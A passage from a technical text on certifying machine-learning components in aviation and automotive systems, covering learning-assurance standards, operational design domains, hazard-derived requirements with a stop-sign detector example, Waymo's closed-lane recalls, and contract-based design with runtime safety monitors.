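Companies also need an industry standard that explains how to meet such rules. The planned standard is ED-324/ARP6983, a joint EUROCAE and SAE response to the 2021 statement of concerns. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, defines a *machine learning constituent* as one or more models together with the data processing they need, which engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. A constituent may contain several pieces of software and hardware or be a small part of one program. Its boundary marks where the ordinary process for aircraft systems ends and the process for machine learning begins.

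Another handover takes place inside the constituent, from the people who train the model to those who build it into avionics. The builders need a *machine learning model description*, a complete account of what the trained network computes that doesn't specify the code or chip to run it on. It would include the layers, the operation each layer performs, the weights and the required numerical precision.

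The separation is useful because the same formula can give different results on different machines. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and a compiler may reorder the additions. The differences are usually tiny, but near a decision boundary they could change "climb" to "descend". With a description of the intended computation, engineers can tell whether a wrong answer came from the training or from the conversion. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to verify that the implementation matches this description after integration, since they cannot do so on individual pieces of software or hardware.

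The August 2025 draft limits the first issue to supervised models that do not adapt in service, and to assurance level C or lower on aircraft. For air traffic control software, which has its own scale, the draft allows one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper initially would. The draft does not cover information security or human factors.

At that time the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The target date is now 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE lists the document as a draft. Its use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to work without examples.

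Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both regulators have reservations about the standard. EASA worried that it would arrive too late to support the agency's rulemaking, a fear that now seems reasonable. The FAA, EASA's US counterpart, objects that the standard focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, and to show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA still treats data as a specification, though. It measures a model's precision against the outputs in the data, and wants the data to cover the valid range of inputs to define the intended behaviour.

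### How a constituent ODD differs from the operational domain

The process depends on knowing which conditions the data must cover. EASA describes them at two levels. The *operational domain* covers the whole system and might include the airspace, weather and altitudes in which the aircraft may use it. The *constituent ODD* (operational design domain) covers one learned component in finer detail. Carmakers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, so the terms are easy to confuse.

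A constituent ODD needs parameters that would make no sense for an aircraft as a whole. For a network that finds runways in camera images, they might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ranges can also differ between the component and the system. A component may work only in better weather than the system does, in which case something else has to take over when the weather gets worse. Occasionally a team makes a range wider than the system needs because the extra training data improve the model's performance.

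Two datasets can cover the same range very differently. One might have landings spread evenly from noon to midnight, and another might have a thousand at noon and one at midnight. EASA therefore expects the constituent ODD to describe distributions as well as ranges, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Engineers can later check whether the data in service still match the recorded distributions.

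Alongside the ODD, the team writes data quality requirements. These cover the data's origin, accuracy and resolution, the quality of the labels, protection against corruption, and whether the data are complete and representative. A reviewer can check many of these requirements directly, such as one that two people label every image and agree on the result.

### From concept to parameters in a collision-avoidance system

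In its guidance, EASA tells developers to define these domains but not how. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center developed a five-step method for doing so and tried it on PyCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. PyCASX draws on ACAS X, which looks up its advice in precalculated tables that are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware. PyCASX compresses these tables into neural networks, with a fallback called Safety Net to correct the errors this introduces.

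The method begins with a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks and typical scenarios. In PyCASX, the system advises the pilots, who first decide whether they can safely follow the advice. Both aircraft broadcast their positions, but the other aircraft may not coordinate its manoeuvre.

The team derives the operational domain from these scenarios as a table in which each row includes or excludes a condition. The PyCASX table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather. The developers assume that any condition missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they have to validate that assumption.

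Next, the team breaks the system into functions and marks the learned ones. PyCASX has to locate other aircraft, work out what to advise, and tell the pilots. It uses machine learning only to calculate the best advice, with one component for vertical manoeuvres (VCAS) and another for horizontal ones (HCAS). Learning assurance therefore applies to these two components, and conventional standards cover the display and the satellite receiver.

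The fourth step turns the operational domain into an ODD for each component. Engineers drop conditions that a component doesn't need and convert the rest into quantities it can use. Here is a selection of the results:

| Condition | Whole system | Vertical component | Horizontal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference between the aircraft, −10,000 to 10,000 ft | Not included |
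| Vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Not included |
| Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | Not included | 0 to 600 knots |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Radio range of at least 20 nautical miles | Not included | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Time until loss of separation | Not included | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 60 s |
| Own aircraft's turn rate capability | At least 3° per second | Not included | At least 3° per second |
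| Pilot's reaction time | Not included | 0 s | 0 s |
| Satellite positioning error | Not included | None | None |

The altitude row shows how the conversion works. VCAS needs the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. If one climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, they close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, so a larger difference cannot lead to a collision within that time. The horizontal limit follows from the same arithmetic. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each close 20 nautical miles in a minute, or about 122,000 feet. A system model is well suited to recording these links, so an engineer who later raises the speed limit can see that the distance range, the radio range and the training data all have to change too.

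The last step uses the ODD to help choose the network's inputs and architecture. The ODD alone doesn't determine them, because the same conditions could be represented as numbers or as images.

Werner and colleagues compared their ODD for HCAS with an earlier one for the same task from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning in aviation. The earlier version has six ranges: the time to loss of separation, the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. The new table includes all six among its 18 attributes, although the accompanying text gives the total as 16. It also adds units, data sources and conditions such as the type of aircraft and how quickly it can turn. These additions seem useful because, without the aircraft type, a developer could fill the dataset with helicopters and still comply, and an aircraft that turns slowly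 may need different advice from one that turns quickly.

The new version is more detailed, but the MLEAP version extends beyond its limits, to 101 seconds, about 185,000 feet and 711 knots. Werner and colleagues also criticise the MLEAP version for lacking distributions, which EASA requires. Their own table gives a distribution only for attributes with a single fixed value, and leaves the other 11 blank until someone collects the data.

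Those blanks omit important information. Suppose a developer spreads VCAS's training examples evenly over altitude differences up to 10,000 feet and times up to 60 seconds. In half of them, the aircraft could not reach the same altitude in the time left, even at their maximum vertical rates. The training set would contain many easy cases and relatively few dangerous ones, although every example lies inside the ODD.

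Some of the fixed values are also unrealistic. The ODD sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, which no pilot can achieve, so taken literally it excludes every real encounter. At 5,000 feet per minute, an aircraft moves more than 400 feet during a five-second delay. Werner and colleagues took the zero-second value from earlier research and list it in the table, so a reviewer can at least challenge it.

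The team judged that its method fully met eight of the 11 requirements it had selected from EASA's guidance and partly met the other three. It was checking whether the right documents exist, and did not test whether networks built from such an ODD give safer advice.

The table format also has a limit that a modelling language could remove. It cannot make one range depend on another, although EASA expects developers to record such dependencies. Werner and colleagues leave this to future extensions of the format. They do suggest SysML v2 for another purpose, to give the tables a formal syntax, and its constraints can also express dependencies. A few of VCAS's conditions might look like this, with an invented rule on the last line of the formula:

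```
constraint def VerticalODD {
    in e : Encounter;
    e.timeToLoss >= 0 and e.timeToLoss <= 60 and
    e.altitudeDifference >= -10000 and e.altitudeDifference <= 10000 and
    (e.flightRule == FlightRule::VFR implies e.climbRate <= 3000)
}
```

The last line limits the climb rate to 3,000 feet per minute, but only for aircraft flying under visual flight rules (VFR). A tool could check every training example, and later every encounter in flight, against this constraint. It could not check the distribution this way, because a distribution belongs to a whole dataset, not a single encounter. The system model would need a separate element for the dataset, with its own constraints.

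### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection is that an ODD contains only the conditions somebody thought of. The National Academies' warning about novelty detection also applies: the training data have to cover all the important directions in which new inputs will vary, and nobody can check this before deployment.

The system for telling bears from dogs relied on the snow in the background. An ODD for it might have listed the animals' size, distance and lighting, and the data might have fully covered every range. If the ODD had omitted the background, a reviewer would still have approved the dataset. EASA proposes that experts review whether the parameters are correct and complete, but those experts could easily make the same omission.

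Ordinary requirements have the same weakness, as defenders can fairly point out. The incubator's designers also relied on their own judgement to list their assumptions, and no test proves that a list of requirements is complete. But an engineer can read the thermostat's code and see that it uses only temperatures and a mode, so the incubator's colour cannot affect it. A network that takes in an image can use anything in the image, including the snow.

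This difference also makes PyCASX a favourable case. Its networks take a few numbers as inputs, so no image background can cause errors, and their outputs can be checked against the correct answers in the original tables. Omitted conditions can still matter, because good advice can become bad if the pilot responds slowly, but there are far fewer conditions to consider than for a camera. Werner and colleagues recommend trying the method on a use case that depends more on data and has no existing standards.

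Engineers have ways to look for missing conditions. They can follow a signal from the object to the sensor and list everything that affects it, such as rain, a dirty window or the lens. They can also examine datasets from similar projects, or draw a diagram of all the entities in a situation and their properties. In the PyCASX study, the existing dataset revealed no new attributes, but the diagram revealed the pilot's reaction time. The National Academies also recommend changing the backgrounds of test images. If an animal's label changes when the snow behind it is removed, the engineers have found a missing condition before deployment, although they have to think of changing the background first.

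MLEAP addresses the related question of how far good results on known data carry over to new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the project is investigating practical ways to produce the "generalisation bounds" that EASA asks for. Such a bound usually has this form:

*with probability at least 1 − δ, error on new data ≤ error on training data + ε*

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and ε is the allowance for new data. A small ε would be valuable evidence because it would limit how much worse the component performs on average in service. But the usual bounds assume new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If the training images contain only bears in snow, the bound does not apply to bears on grass. MLEAP's work can therefore strengthen the case within the conditions a team has sampled, but it does not answer the objection about conditions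 the team missed.

Even the listed conditions are hard to cover in combination. HCAS has ten numerical attributes and a choice between two flight rules. Dividing each numerical range into ten parts gives 20 billion combinations, while the six MLEAP attributes, divided the same way, would give only a million. A more detailed ODD describes the world better but makes data coverage harder to show, so developers have to decide which combinations need the most data.

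The objection seems right about proof, and EASA's caution is consistent with it. The agency excludes the most critical uses for now and asks for further mitigation where developers cannot fully explain a model. The approach is still worth using because it gives reviewers a definite list to challenge and testers a reason to try particular cases. It helps less in deciding which errors matter most. A range of 0 to 60 seconds does not distinguish a mistake with 50 seconds left from one with five seconds left, although the pilot has time to recover only from the first.

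## Deriving the component's requirements from vehicle hazards

Automotive safety engineers begin with the errors that could hurt someone. A pedestrian detector that misses a person ten metres ahead of a moving car could cause a death, while missing someone on a balcony does no harm. Engineers can therefore write requirements about the dangerous errors and leave the rest of the network's behaviour unspecified. They can't define a pedestrian in pixels, but they can state how often the detector may miss one, at what distance and in what weather.

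### How three documents divide the work

If a car drives past a stop sign without braking, a memory fault in its computer may have erased the detection. Every part may instead have worked as built, but the camera could not make out the sign in fog. A third possibility is that the network was trained on too few examples of signs in fog. Carmakers have a separate document for each of these causes, although the last two overlap.

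ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctioning parts. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, which ranges from A to D, the most demanding. ISO 21448, which engineers often call SOTIF (short for "safety of the intended functionality"), covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says the standard addresses limitations in perception, decision-making or specification.

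The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), extends the other two to AI elements. It does not cover hazard analysis, which vehicle engineers do under the older standards. They then pass the resulting safety requirements to the team that builds the learned component.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to a network that estimates a battery's state of charge. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it. ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function, the conventional parts, and any component of the AI system that is not a model. The case study does not need ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors.

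ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general rather than particular methods. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the specification's methods incomplete for large language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, because ISO must convert or withdraw a publicly available specification within six years. By June 2026 ISO listed it as "to be revised", which does not settle whether the next edition will be a full International Standard.

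### From root cause to hazard

ISO 21448 describes how a usually harmless weakness becomes dangerous. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driving system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends, which is a *functional insufficiency*. The narrow view has no effect on a straight road, but when there is a slower vehicle ahead on a bend, the radar detects it late and the car may behave dangerously. The slower vehicle on the bend is the *triggering condition*.

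ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model of where such insufficiencies come from in an AI system. For the stop sign in fog, the whole chain might run as follows:

1. **Root cause:** few of the training images show stop signs in fog.
2. **Functional insufficiency:** the network recognises foggy stop signs poorly.
3. **Triggering condition:** the car approaches a stop sign in fog.
4. **Output insufficiency:** the network reports no stop sign.
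5. **Hazardous behaviour:** the car does not brake.
6. **Hazard:** the car enters the junction while another vehicle is crossing.

Engineers can break the chain at any point. They can collect foggy images, keep the car off the road in fog, or add a map of stop signs so that the car still brakes when it fails to detect one. A system model is useful for comparing these options because each one changes a different element.

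The chain helps only with triggering conditions that have been identified. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the unknown hazardous ones, called area 3, are the hardest to address. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that searches for them in simulation. The tool runs an autonomous system through generated layouts, such as narrow passages and cluttered spaces, and flags any layout in which the system violates a safety limit at any point. The team can then replay the layout and add it to the known hazardous scenarios. The search covers only conditions that the simulator can reproduce.

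### The lifecycle and the argument

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as iterative and based on the V-model. A team derives safety requirements for the AI system, chooses a design, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it and validates it in the vehicle. During operation, the team feeds newly discovered insufficiencies back into the requirements.

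The lifecycle also requires the team to tell the vehicle engineers if the component meets its requirements in only part of its input space. The engineers can then add a safeguard or restrict where the car may drive.

ISO admits that it cannot give detailed requirements that would make every use of AI acceptably safe, because uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast. It therefore asks each project to build its own assurance argument. ISO's August 2024 draft includes a pattern for supervised learning with *assurance claim points*, which are places in the argument where the team attaches a smaller argument for trusting a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence. In the incubator's assurance case, for example, such an argument could justify the assumption that the thermometer is accurate to within 0.1°F.

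### A stop sign, from hazard to test

In January 2025, the British Standards Institution published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example about a network that draws a box around each traffic sign in a camera image and labels it. Another component combines these results over many frames, and a third decides what the car should do.

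A system model could hold the example like this:

| Step | Stop-sign example | Element or link in the system model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to stop at a stop sign | A hazard, linked to the vehicle function that could cause it |
| Limit for the vehicle | A permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | A requirement on the vehicle, linked to the hazard |
| Safety requirement (SR1) | Correct detection in 95% of frames with a stop sign within 80 metres | A derived requirement, allocated to the detector's block |
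| Component requirements (MLR1 and MLR2) | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in the listed rain, fog, glare and damage | Derived requirements with a constraint that a tool can evaluate |
| Data requirement (DR5) | Images for every viable combination of those conditions | A requirement on the dataset, linked to MLR2 |
| Verification | Tests on images that the developers did not collect | A verification case with its result, linked to MLR1 and MLR2 |

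SysML has no built-in element for a hazard, but the Object Management Group's RAAML extension adds one. ISO/PAS 8800 requires many of the links. Each refined safety requirement must trace to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency, and dataset requirements must trace to safety requirements. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) connects these dataset links to the triggering conditions in ISO 21448, so an engineer could follow a link from "fog" to the images the team collected because of it.

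The 80 metres in SR1 depend on the car's top speed and worst-case braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop within that distance by braking at a gentle 1.2 metres per second squared, but a car at 100 km/h needs to brake four times as hard. If the model stores this relationship as a constraint, an engineer who raises the speed limit will see that SR1 is no longer valid.

SR1 also measures accuracy per frame, although the hazard is missing a sign altogether. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs and each appears in 50 frames. A detector that finds 19 of them in every frame and never finds the twentieth is correct in 95% of frames. It meets SR1, but the car drives through the junction at the twentieth sign without stopping. SR1 would work better if misses were scattered at random, but a sign hidden by a branch in one frame tends to be hidden in the next. Adding a limit on consecutive missed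 frames would bring the requirement closer to the hazard.

Another requirement, SR2, covers false detections of stop signs, since needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Hawkins writes that the component shall not detect a nonexistent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this permits false detections in up to 99% of frames. The intended limit is presumably 1%, which a constraint such as *falseDetectionRate < 0.01* would state unambiguously. Even that limit allows about 18 false detections a minute at 30 frames per second, so the car's safety depends heavily on how the next component combines the frames. SR3 requires the network to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

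Developers usually score a detector's predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover, rather than by measuring the error in metres. Mean average precision then combines the share of real signs the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Hawkins uses this single score to represent SR1, SR2 and SR3, and warns that a team must justify the threshold of 0.90 against all three.

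That justification looks difficult. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs and never gives a false alarm scores 0.90 in the usual calculation. It passes MLR1 but misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows. A team could fix this by raising the threshold or by keeping the limit on misses as a separate requirement. The step from MLR1 to SR1 is an obvious place for an assurance claim point in the assurance case.

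The detector must handle four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 types of sign in the dataset, which has about 52,000 images. Some combinations are impossible and the team merges some rare signs, but many of the remaining combinations would still have few images or none. EASA's constituent ODD raises the same coverage problem for aircraft.

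Hawkins describes several compromises in the image data. The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not use. The images were also taken with a different camera, though at the same resolution. Too few show heavy rain, so the team creates more with a generative AI model and checks a random sample. The generator is also a learned component, and a system model should record it because unrealistic rain could mistrain the detector.

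For verification, people who took no part in the development build a test set that includes hard combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Whether it meets MLR2 depends on where "high" fog falls on that scale. If high fog lies above 0.5, the team must report the shortfall, and Hawkins suggests the vehicle engineers could then limit the car to lighter fog.

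The top of the table is the least developed part. Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted misses per 1,000 miles, so nobody can recalculate the 95% in SR1. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a similar but more general objection. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The objection seems right, and it is serious because the whole approach depends on deriving the component's limits from the vehicle's. Showing through testing that a component meets a very low error rate is another problem.

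### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole product, including maintenance, remote support and how other road users behave around the vehicle. The standard lists topics the safety case must address, along with known pitfalls, but sets no pass mark for a detector. It also requires an independent assessor to review the safety case.

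Its most useful addition for a system model is the *safety performance indicator*, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case remains true. If the case claims that the car stays out of closed lanes, the indicator might be the number of closed lanes entered per 100,000 freeway miles. An engineer can link that number to the claim. When the number exceeds its limit, the claim is false or in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

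### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

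Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents.

Waymo had recalled its cars for a similar problem earlier in the year. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers six cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to Waymo, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

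These explanations concern different links in the chain. Failing to recognise the zone is an output insufficiency in perception, while recognising it but ranking another hazard above it is a planning problem that a better detector would not fix. Waymo's wording does not specify how often each occurred, and the report does not attribute either to a particular learned component.

The public accounts of the November events give no technical cause, so it is unclear whether perception, planning or something else failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports only that a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in "unusual circumstances", and that Waymo is still working on the remedy.

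The events do reveal a weakness in verifying the fix for a known hazard. Closed freeway lanes were a known scenario by autumn. By 29 June, Waymo had given every affected car software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a California official said the new incidents came after those corrective actions. The fix may have missed some kinds of closure, the tests may have been too easy, or a later change may have undone part of the fix. In any of these cases, a requirement that looked verified in July needed reopening, and a system model could have shown this if Waymo's engineers had linked each new incident to that requirement.

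Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these events might suggest. Sataua reports that the company counts 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than for comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo's software keeps changing, so past results may not reflect how the current cars perform.

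The crash comparison and the ban are compatible because they concern different claims. The comparison covers all kinds of driving, and the freeway incidents would not change its injury figure because they injured nobody. California's regulators were concerned about what could happen when a car drives into a place where people are working. An assurance case could cite the 82% to support the claim that the cars cause fewer injuries overall, but it would need separate evidence about closed lanes. For now, Waymo is avoiding the triggering condition by keeping its cars off freeways, which prevents them from entering a closed freeway lane whichever component was at fault.

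## Bounding the component with contracts and monitors

Specialists in formal methods want to build protection like Waymo's freeway pause into the vehicle itself. They design the parts around a neural network so that its mistakes do not cause an accident. The safety claim then depends on the architecture, and the network only has to perform well enough to be useful.

The UK's Military Aviation Authority takes much the same position in its guidance notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (MAA/RN/2025/04, October 2025), which covers AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The authority wants designers to reduce the criticality of AI parts as far as practicable, for example by adding safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques" that bound what the whole system can do. Early applications should use models that stay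 fixed after training, within a defined operational domain. For drones whose software adapts in flight, the authority suggests "safety net" architectures, manual overrides and kill switches. It considers testing an AI part in every foreseeable condition infeasible, so designers should expect anomalous behaviour and prepare for it.

If a monitor reliably catches a network's dangerous outputs, the network's failure alone no longer causes an accident, so designers can argue that the network is less critical and needs a lower assurance level. The monitor then needs the higher level, but it is conventional software, which engineers know how to certify. EASA will initially refuse learned components at the two most demanding levels, so for some functions this may be the only way to use one.

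### Assumptions, guarantees and how they combine

To argue from the architecture, engineers need to know what each part relies on and what it delivers. A contract records this as an assumption *A* about the part's surroundings and a guarantee *G* that the part meets when *A* holds.

Theorists treat the assumption *A* and the guarantee *G* as sets of *behaviours*. A behaviour is a complete record of every variable in the system over time, such as during one drive. *A* contains the behaviours in which the surroundings meet the part's needs, and *G* contains those in which the part functions as required. A part meets its contract if every behaviour it can produce in *A* is also in *G*. The contract places no requirements on the part outside *A*, so theorists usually add all the behaviours outside *A* to *G*, which simplifies the formulas.

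A contract (*A′*, *G′*) *refines* another contract (*A*, *G*) if

*A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G*

One component can replace another if its contract covers at least the same operating conditions and guarantees at least the same performance. Brakes that slow a car at 6 m/s² on wet and dry roads can therefore replace brakes that guarantee 5 m/s² on dry roads only.

*Composition* gives the contract for two parts working together:

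*G = G₁ ∩ G₂*

*A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)*

When two components are combined, both of their guarantees hold for the pair. Both of their assumptions must also hold, except where one component's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. Suppose a brake controller assumes that obstacle reports are at most 0.2 seconds old. If the detector guarantees this, the rest of the system does not have to ensure it.

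### Checking a whole system with AGREE

AGREE, the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment, automates this reasoning for models written in AADL. An engineer attaches a contract to each component and one to the system. For each component, AGREE tries to prove that its assumptions hold, given the system's assumptions and the guarantees of the other components. It then tries to prove one last statement:

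*system assumptions so far, and all component guarantees so far → system guarantee now*

*ReLIC* (2021) counts N + 1 proofs for a system with N components. The proofs use only the contracts, so engineers can check a design before any supplier has written code.

Contracts can be circular. Suppose two components feed each other, and each guarantees a positive output if its input is positive. Each assumption then depends on the other component's guarantee, and nothing establishes either guarantee. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) explains that AGREE avoids this by putting the components in order. At any given time step, a component can rely only on the current guarantees of components earlier in the order and on any guarantee from the previous step.

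Backes and colleagues applied AGREE to a NASA flight control system with four computers, each of which sends a signal to every actuator. The system guarantees, among other things, that the average of the four signals stays within limits, however many units fail. When one computer fails, its signal drops to zero and the other three multiply theirs by 4/3, which keeps the average unchanged. On a laptop, AGREE proved the system's contract in 7 seconds and the computers' shared contract in 115 seconds. The team also found mistakes in the written requirements, some just by trying to formalise the English.

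The original requirement concerned how easily a pilot could fly the aircraft after a failure, which is rated subjectively. Backes and colleagues replaced it with precise properties that are necessary for good handling but do not ensure it, so the proof is sound but covers less than the original requirement.

For a learned component, the bigger gap is at the bottom of the model, where AGREE assumes the components' contracts are true and engineers have to verify them by other means. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) warns that mistakes in this verification can make AGREE's result incorrect. If an engineer gives a pedestrian detector the guarantee "reports every pedestrian", AGREE will treat it as true and may well produce a logically valid proof that the car is safe, even though the guarantee is false.

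### The requirement left for a missing part

AGREE checks contracts that engineers have already written. The *quotient* works in the other direction. If engineers know the system's contract and the contracts of every part but one, it gives the requirement for the missing part. With the system contract (*A*, *G*) and the combined contract of the neighbours (*Aₙ*, *Gₙ*), the missing part has

*assumption: A ∩ Gₙ*

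*guarantee: (G ∩ Aₙ) ∪ not (A ∩ Gₙ)*

The quotient is the contract for the missing component. It lets the component assume that the system's environment meets the system's assumptions and that neighbouring components meet their guarantees. The component must then provide the system's guarantee and satisfy its neighbours' assumptions. Any weaker contract would allow a component that makes the system violate its contract, so the quotient leaves the designer as much freedom as possible.

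People easily forget the assumptions of neighbouring components when they write a requirement by hand. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* demonstrates this with a simulated warehouse robot that has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. Every part is fixed except the local controller, which sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The mission doesn't limit the turning rate, but the perception system does, because the camera image and the lidar scan no longer line up if the robot turns too fast. The quotient therefore limits the controller to 0.8 radians per second whenever a person is in view.

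The controller also cannot see the true distance to the worker. It receives a reported distance, which may be 0.30 metres too long and 0.40 seconds old. The team therefore strengthened the quotient into a requirement on the reported distance:

- The required clearance, the reporting error and two small allowances add up to 0.74 metres.
- At its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot may have moved another 0.23 metres since the observation and before its next command.
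- The worker, approaching at up to 1.5 m/s, may have moved another 0.68 metres.

At top speed, the controller must keep the reported distance above about 1.6 metres to ensure a true distance of at least 0.40 metres.

SysML v2 expresses requirements as assumed and required constraints, but it doesn't define a quotient, so the team computes the quotient with separate software. The team then adds the strengthened result to the model as an ordinary requirement, links it to the system requirement it came from and to the controller that must satisfy it, and attaches a note of the calculation.

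The team then compared this derived requirement with one that covered only the mission and assumed the neighbours were perfect. Of 384 candidate designs, 12 met the derived requirement, and all 12 were safe even with the neighbours at the limits of their contracts. The mission-only requirement was met by 112 designs, of which 88 were unsafe at those limits. One of the unsafe designs passed all 30 ordinary simulated runs. When the team searched for a setting near the limits, that design broke the clearance rule in 6 of 22 runs and came within 0.14 metres of the worker.

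The derived requirement's safety margin also rules out some safe designs. In an earlier trial with 288 designs, 24 were safe, but only 12 of those met the requirement. When the team allowed perception reports to be 0.8 seconds old, 12 designs were still safe, but none met the requirement. Rejecting some safe designs seems acceptable when the alternative is mostly unsafe ones, although the evidence comes from one robot in one simulated warehouse.

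### A worked stopping distance

The same reasoning works on paper for a road vehicle. A car travels at 10 m/s towards a person standing in its path. The brakes guarantee a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a dry road. The total delay, from the camera taking an image to the brakes taking effect, is 0.5 seconds. The distance the car needs is

*stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

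*= 10 × 0.5 + 100 ÷ 10 = 5 + 10 = 15 metres*

To guarantee that the car stops in time, the detector must report every obstacle in the car's path while it is still more than 15 metres away.

| Speed | Delay | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Detector must report beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.0 s | 10 m | 10 m | 20 m |
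| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.0 s | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m |

Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 m/s more than triples the stopping distance. At 10 m/s, doubling the delay adds only 5 metres, and a wet road that halves the deceleration increases the distance from 15 to 25 metres. The formula belongs in the system model as a constraint, like the one used to derive the stop-sign detector's 80 metres.

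A conventional monitor can check much of this while the car is moving by measuring speed from the wheels, delay from time stamps and deceleration from an accelerometer. If the delay grows to 1 second and the detector is reliable only to 15 metres, the monitor can lower the speed limit to 8.2 m/s, at which the car can again stop within 15 metres. It can also brake whenever a reported obstacle comes within the stopping distance.

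The monitor can do less about the detector's own guarantee. Suppose the detector first reports a pedestrian at 12 metres. The car travels 5 metres before the brakes take effect, brakes over the remaining 7, and hits the pedestrian at about 5.5 m/s. The monitor can record that the report came 3 metres too late, but it cannot distinguish a slow detector from a pedestrian who had just stepped out from behind a van. The second case would violate an assumption about the surroundings rather than the detector's guarantee.

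If the detector never reports the pedestrian, the monitor records no violation, because the speed, delay and brakes are all within limits and the list of obstacles is empty, as it would be on a clear road.

### A fallback that lists every error

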